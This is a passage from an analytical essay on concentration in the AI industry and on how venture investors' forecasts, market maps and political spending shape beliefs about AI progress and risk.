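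The listing gave Anthropic access to far more capital than almost any rival startup has, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up in training. Anthropic also had to publish its finances, so outsiders no longer have to rely on investors' estimates of its sales. Menlo Ventures now congratulates Anthropic on the offering on the web page that carries its 2026 report.

### Nvidia, the clouds and the regulators

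Nvidia has a stronger position than any model company. In its latest quarter it sold data center products at a rate of $430 billion a year, about 2.4 times what Menlo estimates businesses were spending to use AI. Its market share cannot be calculated from its sales alone, because Google and others also design chips. The largest cloud companies bought 56 percent of Nvidia's data center products, and customers that large can bargain over prices or build their own chips.

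The cloud market was less concentrated than the model market at last count. The 2023 shares that Lauten and George cited for Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 1,673 points to the index. But the cloud companies also profit when the model companies grow. At OpenAI's run-rate revenue of about $50 billion, Microsoft's 20 percent share of that revenue would be worth about $10 billion a year.

Competition authorities were worried about these ties before 2026. In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that companies controlling computing power and other inputs could use that control to hold back rivals. In January 2025, staff at the U.S. Federal Trade Commission reported that the cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the labs to spend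 much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff thought this could make it more expensive for the labs to change suppliers and harder for other developers to get computing power, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra reached a similar view in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They saw fierce competition among model companies at the time, but expected the high fixed cost of training to push the market toward concentration. They also warned about vertical integration.

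### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Coding tools show how vertical integration works. A startup such as Cursor pays a model company to process its users' requests, but model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Suppose a programmer pays a startup $100 a month, the startup pays a model company $60, and answering the requests costs the model company $20. The model company makes $40, but if it sells its own tool for $70 instead, it makes $50 and the programmer saves $30. The startup would have to cut its margin from $40 to $10 to match that price.

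The programmer benefits in this example, which is one reason economists do not treat vertical integration as harmful in itself. But the programmer could be harmed later if the startup closes and the model company raises its price. A model company could also give its own tool the newest model first, or use a startup's purchases to learn which products are worth copying.

In September 2026, Claude Code and Codex received 70 percent of business spending on coding tools, according to Rojas. If they split that share equally, they would add 2,450 points to a concentration index, and they would add more if, as Rojas reports, one was well ahead. The Bessemer investor had expected coding to consolidate sooner than AI video, because techniques that improve one coding tool carry over easily to others.

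Rojas attributes the concentration to switching costs, because teams build their tests and reviews around one assistant. Those costs may protect the leaders in the future, but they do not explain how the leaders gained their position. Nearly all of the two products' sales were less than a year old, which means many customers must have adopted them recently, and some had probably used another tool before.

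The labs were also selling general assistants. Menlo put spending on chatbots at $25 billion and spending on assistants from other companies at $9.5 billion. If these figures cover the same category, the labs received the other $15.5 billion. Adding coding brings their total to at least $39.5 billion, or 51 percent of all business spending on AI applications.

Hwang reports that Sequoia is now among the investors who expect most of the value to go to the leading model companies. In 2024, Sequoia had expected model companies to leave most applications to others.

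Startups can reduce their dependence by building their own models on top of open ones, as Cursor has done with a Chinese model. In the example above, a startup that could do the same work for $25 of rented computing could charge $70 and still make $45. Few developers have done this. According to 观察者网, the share who train existing models further rose from 6 to 10 percent in 2026, and 91 percent of those relied on outside partners.

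### Prices, switching and open models

A concentrated market can still be competitive if customers can leave. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies used models from at least three families in testing or production, a share that had risen from 68 percent in less than a year. Ramp's records show a similar overlap among paying customers. They show 44.8 percent of businesses paying Anthropic, 40.6 percent paying OpenAI and 56.8 percent paying for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent pay both, or at least half of those that pay for AI.

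A company that uses several models can still spend most of its money on one. If it spends $90 on one supplier and $5 on each of two others, it counts as using three. A second supplier mainly makes it easier to move work later.

It is less clear how often businesses switch suppliers. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) took Ramp's data as a sign that businesses change models easily according to performance, price and rules about data. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, however, only 11 percent of those building AI products had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A business that adds OpenAI without dropping Anthropic would appear as a new OpenAI customer in Ramp's data but might not count as a switch in Menlo's.

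The leaders' positions have not been secure. OpenAI lost nearly half its share between 2023 and 2025, and Google lost more than half of its share in the following year. In August 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was regaining ground at companies using Ramp. In October, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI raised its share of Ramp's business customers by 2.2 percentage points, to 6.3 percent. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to create a three-way race and push prices down.

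Prices were already falling. In Ramp's data, the average price of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, dropped 21 percent in a month. Spending on tokens still rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, so customers must have used nearly 30 percent more of them. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts. Anthropic could refuse some customers, but this let OpenAI win them over by being more flexible. Price cuts and discounts still cost Anthropic 3 to 4 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

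Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed ones. Their usage grew 22.5-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as that of closed models. Yet their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. At these prices, open models' 19 percent share of tokens works out to about 4 percent of spending.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how closed models' prices changed. Open models' average price had fallen by about 70 percent, from around $0.43. A year earlier, open models had 11 percent of usage and 6 percent of spending, which implies that closed models cost between $0.75 and $0.90 on average. Closed models' average price therefore fell much less than open models' did. Cheaper versions of older closed models were available, but many customers moved to expensive new ones. In mid-2025 Menlo found that 45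 percent of Anthropic's users were using Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release. In October 2026 the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in Ramp's data, up slightly from September.

### The early 2023 predictions, scored

Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado expected many successful companies at every level and saw no lasting moats. The first prediction was wrong for models, where three companies had 95 percent of business spending by September 2026, but closer to the truth for applications. Tully and colleagues counted at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million in run-rate revenue in 2025, although the labs were soon taking about half of application spending. The claim about moats holds up better for individual companies than for the leading labs as a group. OpenAI's early lead did not last, but the cost of training kept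 most newcomers from displacing the group. Infrastructure companies have done well so far, as the essay predicted.

Luke Sernau, the Google engineer, was wrong to expect customers to abandon closed models for free ones. He could still argue that the free models were never comparable, because Menlo estimated in mid-2025 that they trailed the best closed models by nine to 12 months. His forecast would then be hard to refute, but he would have to concede that businesses will pay a great deal for a lead of a year or less. His prediction that open models would overtake OpenAI has failed on both usage and spending.

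Jerry Chen of Greylock thought open models would let application companies keep more of their customers' money. Cursor's use of a Chinese model suggests that open models can do this, but the three leading labs' share of business spending on AI still rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year, partly because they took over applications. Chen's alternative forecast, that "perhaps scale becomes the ultimate moat," was better than his main one.

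Bessemer's warning about thin profits has held up better than the concentration figures would suggest. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* put the combined cash burn of Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $30 billion a year, mostly because of training. OpenAI was still making heavy losses in late 2026, and Anthropic slipped back into an operating loss in the third quarter. Yet Anthropic spends only a small part of its revenue on serving customers, and it could be very profitable if it spent less on research without losing them. Bessemer's prediction therefore remains open for the labs, but it was wrong for Nvidia, which has earned enormous profits from AI for years.

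Lauten and George expected incumbents to keep growing while newcomers slowly gained on them, which is roughly what happened. Menlo estimated, according to SaaStr, that AI reduced the growth of application software from about 13 to 11 percent a year. Menlo also found little evidence that businesses were replacing the core systems that hold their customer, staff and financial records. The cloud market was a less reliable guide to the model layer. Three companies held about two thirds of it after nearly two decades, but the three leading model companies passed that share of their own market within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

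## How investor accounts shape beliefs about AI progress and risk

When an investor predicts that a certain kind of company will do well, founders may start more such companies and other investors may fund them. The prediction can then help make itself come true, or attract so many competitors that nobody makes money. The closest studies of how a chart can do this concern Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses on which software to buy. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, have studied firms like Gartner for years. In *After Hype* (2026), they argue that hype has become a business in its own right, with people who make and manage it for a living.

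### A ranking that changed a project

Gartner's best-known chart is the Magic Quadrant, a square that compares software suppliers. A supplier sits further right if Gartner thinks well of its plans, and higher up if Gartner thinks it can carry them out. Gartner calls the suppliers at the top right "leaders".

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams found that buyers used Gartner's chart even though they distrusted it. Clients joked that it might be flawed. Suppliers worked hard on it, and one marketing director said Gartner's questionnaire required a response of about 50 pages. The paper also reports a rumor that some executives measure each new chart with a ruler to see whether their company has moved.

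In one case, Gartner's chart seems to have affected the software itself. An IT manager, whom the researchers call Sergio, had hired a supplier placed poorly on the chart to build a customer management system. The project started well but then floundered. Sergio began speaking about every two weeks with the Gartner analyst who covered the supplier, and told the supplier that Gartner was watching the project for evidence that it could deliver. He then reported that the supplier was "throwing in highly competent resources" to finish on time. Finishing on time would give Gartner a reason to move the supplier up the chart.

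Pollock and Williams could read the emails, so they saw these steps as they happened, but the supplier might have sent the extra staff anyway. Sergio did not have to believe the ranking, because the supplier cared about it. He told the supplier that whether he agreed with Gartner was "something else."

### How many names fit on a page

Pollock and Rory Duncan, who had worked at the research firm IDC, presented research showing that the size of a chart can affect where a market is divided. According to the Analyst Observatory (2024), a Magic Quadrant can hold only 15 to 25 suppliers and stay readable, so analysts split a category when it gets crowded. One supplier complained that Gartner-style reshuffling had put it into a category where people "don't really fit."

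An analyst who wanted no more than 15 suppliers on a chart tried to split one crowded category into products for small businesses and products for large ones. The suppliers had not sorted themselves that way, and some wanted to appear in only one half. Suppose 30 companies sell payroll software, and an analyst puts 15 on each chart to stay within the limit. A business with 400 employees that looks only at the large-business chart will not ask the other 15 companies for bids.

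According to Gartner's *FAQ*, the firm chooses markets that are "established, distinct and viable" and where a comparison would help its clients. This is compatible with the fieldwork, since a chart with 40 overlapping names would not help them. But a reader who knew only the *FAQ* might think the software itself determines the boundary between two categories.

Sociologists call a description performative if it changes what it describes. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between four results of using a theory: it may have no visible effect, make some difference, make the world more like the theory, or make the world less like it. Moore's law, which said that computer chips would keep getting more powerful at a steady rate, is the usual example of a prediction that came true because people acted on it. Chip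 companies believed it and paid for the research needed to keep up. Pollock and Williams caution that belief is not enough, because what a prediction claims and how much work went into it also matter.

A market map can also undermine its own forecast by attracting new companies to a category it presents as promising. If five companies share $50 million of sales and 45 more companies enter, the category's sales would have to rise tenfold, to $500 million, to keep average sales per company the same.

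### What carries over to venture maps

Venture maps have limited room, which is partly why Turck deleted the security box from his. Companies also relabel themselves to fit a popular category, as Turck found in 2024.

The Magic Quadrant compares suppliers for Gartner clients, many of whom are about to buy software, whereas a venture map usually ranks nobody and much of its audience is founders and other investors. Nobody seems to have studied how buyers use venture maps when making a purchase, as Pollock and Williams did for the Magic Quadrant, so it would be a mistake to assume that buyers use the two in the same way.

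Gartner and venture firms also have different interests. Critics have accused Gartner of being too close to the suppliers it assesses, and it has responded with a code of ethics, internal review and published criteria. A venture firm owns shares in some of the companies on its map, and its own investments can make part of its forecast come true. If it calls a category promising and then invests $20 million in it, funding for the category rises by $20 million even if the map influences no other investor.

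The venture firm Norwest gives an example of how a new category might help a startup. In June 2023 Gartner named a category of tools for investigating attacks on cloud computers and listed more than a dozen sample suppliers, including the young company Gem Security. Gartner called Gem a "Cool Vendor" that October, and the security company Wiz bought it in March 2024. Gartner's attention may have helped Gem, but the same events could have happened because Gartner and Wiz both recognized a good company.

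### From a name to a funding round

The name "generative AI" was in use before Sequoia's map. Gartner put it on a list of technology trends in October 2021, almost a year before Huang and Grady's essay. Sequoia nevertheless said in 2023 that one of its successes was that the market had "kept the 'generative AI' moniker." The firm may have helped popularize the name, but ChatGPT must have done far more to spread it.

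The essay spread within days. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) told newsletter readers that Sequoia was "literally requesting people start new AI companies." It also mentioned essays by Ben Thompson and Sarah Guo from the same week, so others were making the case at the same time as Sequoia. Nvidia invited Grady and Huang onto its podcast, and Caulfield's *Sequoia Capital’s Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI* recommended it "for insights into the future." Nvidia stood to gain from the essay's success, since founders who followed its advice would need computing power.

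Some press coverage made investors' claims sound more certain than they were. A caption in The Decoder presented Sequoia's 2022 chart as what the firm "expects" by 2030, without the warning that the later dates were a guess. David Cahn based his 2023 estimate of how much revenue AI needs on a forecast of Nvidia's sales rate by the end of that year, but a TechCrunch story carried by StrictlyVC (2026) said he had been reacting to Nvidia's "reported annual GPU revenue of $50 billion."

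When WellSaid Labs advertised its place on Huang's map, Ramirez pointed out that some categories were still empty. Ramirez also quoted Huang on what a founder in the startup program Y Combinator should be doing: "pointing my guns at one of these models." A founder who had heard that advice would have seen an empty category as a business opportunity.

The evidence gets weaker with each step toward the money.

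| Step | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The name spread | Sequoia Capital listed it as a success | How much Sequoia contributed |
| Others repeated the essay | Workweek, The Decoder and Nvidia's podcast | Whether it changed readers' minds |
| Companies advertised their inclusion | WellSaid's announcement | Whether customers or investors responded |
| Founders followed | Sequoia's inbox filled with pitches for AI products | How many founders had seen the essay or map |
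| Money followed | Funding totals rose | What would have happened without the map |

The last two steps are very hard to judge because ChatGPT came out so soon after the map and gave founders and investors a much better reason to be excited than the map had.

### Effects that researchers have measured

No published study seems to have measured how appearing on a venture market map affects a company's funding. Research on similar questions suggests that names and fashions can matter a great deal. The economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74 percent more than expected, regardless of how much business they did online. The buyers were ordinary shareholders in a stock market bubble, though, and venture investors have more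 time to examine a company.

In 2019 the London venture firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40 percent of them. Startups with the AI label raised 15 to 50 percent more per funding round than other technology companies. The label may have attracted money, but companies with real AI products may also have deserved or needed more.

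Organizational researchers Elizabeth Pontikes and William Barnett found that software companies crowded into markets after conspicuous venture investments. Companies that went against this trend were more likely to stay in business, raise money and go public. If the same is true of AI, founders who use a market map to see where others are going might do best to choose a different market.

A researcher could use the two versions of Huang's map to test the effect directly, by comparing the later funding of companies she added to the second version with that of similar companies that people suggested but she left out. ChatGPT would have affected both groups, but the comparison would still be imperfect because Huang presumably added the companies she thought were better.

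### Two forecasts from one firm

Investors have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2022, Sequoia forecast much slower progress in coding than occurred, and its 2023 correction predicted film-quality video too early. The firm's partners then disagreed with one another about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

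In December 2025, *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) reported a "new consensus" that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest. People in Silicon Valley had often mentioned 2027, but Cahn thought they had been retreating from that date since June. His evidence was podcast interviews with the researchers Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever. Interviews with three well-known people are a poor measure of consensus, though such people can influence it. Cahn also expected delays in building data centers in 2026, while the use of AI kept growing.

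In January 2026, Cahn's colleagues Grady and Huang wrote in Sequoia's *2026: This is AGI* that "AGI is here, now." They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said that, as investors, they were in no position to propose a technical definition. Cahn gave no definition. Both essays could be right if he meant something much harder by AGI than they did. Someone who read only his essay would have a very different idea of how far AI had progressed from someone who read only theirs.

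Cahn's July 2026 update described a "material re-acceleration" in data center spending, which he credited to agents that could work on long tasks. His estimate of the revenue needed from customers rose 40 percent in the year to June 2025 and 79 percent in the next 13 months. He did not revisit AGI, and the AGI date he reported in December may still prove right. But anyone who took his "Year of Delays" to mean that AI was slowing down would have been wrong within seven months.

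Even Grady and Huang may have been too cautious. They thought agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes, and they forecast reliable day-long tasks by 2028. They cited the research group METR, which had found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 30 minutes becomes an eight-hour day after four doublings, or 28 months, which fits their forecast. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably," but progress was clearly ahead of the forecast.

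Investors can also care less about the pace of progress than other people. In early 2024 Turck asked whether generative AI was heading for a plateau, because developers might run out of data or computing power, or because language models could not reason. He concluded that the answer might matter less to founders and investors, who would have "years of business opportunity" even if progress stopped the next day. That is sensible business advice, but whether progress stops is among the most important questions for someone judging how dangerous AI might become.

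### Why weak sales say little about ability

The low daily use that Sequoia Capital reported in 2023 may partly reflect how often people need a task done, although people sometimes take investors' gloomier figures as evidence that AI does not work very well. Each customer might use an app that prepared perfect tax returns on only one day a year. In the month they used it, the ratio of daily to monthly use would be about 3 percent, and almost nobody would return the next month.

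Price, habit, awkward design and employers' rules can also keep people from using a capable model. Grady made this point to founders at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), advising them to exploit a "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what large companies have put to use. If that gap is large enough to support new companies, low adoption is a poor measure of what models can do.

Cahn's revenue gap is an even less direct measure of what models can do. If customers spend $100 billion on AI in each of two years while chip purchases double, the gap grows, even though the new chips may have produced much better models. The gap is evidence about how long the spending can last, which matters for progress because investors who lose money may stop paying to train the next generation of models.

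Strong sales are some evidence of an AI system's ability. When programmers keep paying large bills for coding agents, the agents are probably doing something useful. Weak sales, however, are compatible with almost any level of ability. They also don't show that a model poses little risk, since a single malicious user could do serious damage with a model that can find unknown flaws in banks' software.

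### Where investors put the dangers

Sequoia Capital's 2022 essay has a two-sentence section called "Hurdles and Risks." In it, the partners mention "kinks around business models and technology" and describe questions about "copyright, trust & safety and costs" as far from settled. Harm to other people falls under "trust & safety," one item in that list. Caulfield reports that on Nvidia's podcast the partners also discussed biased and harmful outputs and the need for regulation, and Ramirez quotes Huang as wanting a "constructive dialogue" because no legal framework existed. The essay is an incomplete record of their views, but it was the version most people passed on.

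The 2023 essay has an item headed "Copyright and ethics and existential dread," but everything specific in it concerns artists, intellectual property or regulation, and the partners never explain the dread. Earlier in the essay, they list debates over "looming superintelligence" among the signs that the excitement was fading. They then use the words "perhaps most worryingly" to introduce a rumor in Silicon Valley that generative AI was not useful. Investors may well worry more about whether a product is useful than about whether it is dangerous.

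The safety box that Turck added to his 2024 map mostly covered problems that customers will pay to avoid, such as false answers. Suppose a safeguard costs a bank $1 million a year and prevents an average of $10 million in harm, only $200,000 of which would fall on the bank. The bank has no financial reason to buy it, so a startup selling it would struggle to get onto a market map. A map of safety products can therefore omit the risks that the market does least to reduce.

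Sequoia's announcement of AGI describes an agent that spends 31 minutes finding someone for a founder to hire. The agent identifies people who have been posting less on social media, treats this as a possible sign that they are unhappy at work, and picks a woman whose employer has just laid off staff. The partners present this as a success and do not ask whether she would mind. In their one passage on failure, they say that agents invent facts, lose track and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction, and that these faults are "increasingly fixable." They then imagine agents doing a century's work by 2037, but do not discuss how anyone would check it.

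### Manifestos and campaign money

In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Marc Andreessen discussed the dangers of AI at length in order to dismiss most of them. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no desires and so will not decide to kill anyone. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with this. He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI. His claim that AI has no desires does not address many AI researchers' worry that a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal people gave it.

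He also compared supporters of regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of the Prohibition era. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, and bootleggers because they could profit from the ban. In AI, he wrote, some people sincerely feared disaster, while established companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. The comparison also applies to him, because his firm invests in startups that would have to pay to comply with new rules.

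His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," published in October, declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." It described existential risk, trust and safety, and technology ethics as some of the names for a campaign against technology. Slowing AI could cost lives if it delayed a medicine. Whether it would cost more lives than it saved depends on how likely AI is to cause a disaster, which the manifesto did not try to estimate.

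Investors then put money behind these views. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 elections. It wanted one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which was also venture-funded, gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supported AI safeguards. The donations are good evidence of what the donors wanted from politicians but much weaker evidence of what voters came to believe.

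Some investors have called for tighter control of AI. Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI startups and co-written several editions of Nathan Benaich's yearly survey, called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI" in an April 2023 Financial Times essay. The British government soon chose him to lead its new AI taskforce. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, signed an open letter that spring asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Owning shares in AI companies does not determine what a person says about them, although Hogarth and Tallinn were unusual.

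### Who pays when investors are wrong

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that venture capital depends on promises nobody can check. What he calls "deep hype" places the payoff so far in the future that it can keep attracting money and attention for years, whereas ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints people. He thinks deep hype also helps investors present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the right people to guide technology.

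Sequoia's forecasts fit part of his description. Anyone can test the forecast that AI will reliably complete day-long tasks by 2028, but the forecast that it will do a century's work by 2037 is not yet testable. Pollock and Williams similarly argued in 2010 that forecasters are much easier to hold to account for short-term predictions than for distant ones.

His political argument is less convincing. He says AGI hype serves both "cyberlibertarians," who oppose democratic control of technology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future. But the two groups often oppose each other on regulation. Many longtermists take the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, while Andreessen called existential risk part of a campaign against technology. The paper is also theoretical. It analyzes prominent people's statements but does not measure whether those statements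 changed anyone's investments or beliefs.

Investors' accounts of AI deserve some credence because investors lose money when they are wrong, while professors and journalists usually do not. An investor who put $100 million into a chatbot company has a strong reason to find out whether people want another chatbot, and that pressure may partly explain why Sequoia wrote frankly in 2023 about poor retention.

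A venture fund can be wrong about most of its companies and still do very well. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 startups, and 19 of them fail completely. If the other returns 60 times the investment, the fund turns $100 million into $300 million. Missing that one company would have been a far worse mistake than backing any of the failures, so an investor has good reason to lean toward optimism. Most of the money at risk also belongs to the fund's outside investors, and the managers commonly collect an annual fee of around 2 percent whether or not the fund makes a profit.

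Investors have more financial reason to be right about demand than about harm to others. A fund that overestimates demand for copywriting software will lose money on it, but if it underestimates the harm that a successful product does to people who never bought it, those people bear most of the consequences. Investors also have less financial reason to be right about the distant future, because a venture fund typically lasts about ten years. One that opened in 2026 would probably have returned its money by the time anyone could check a forecast for 2037.
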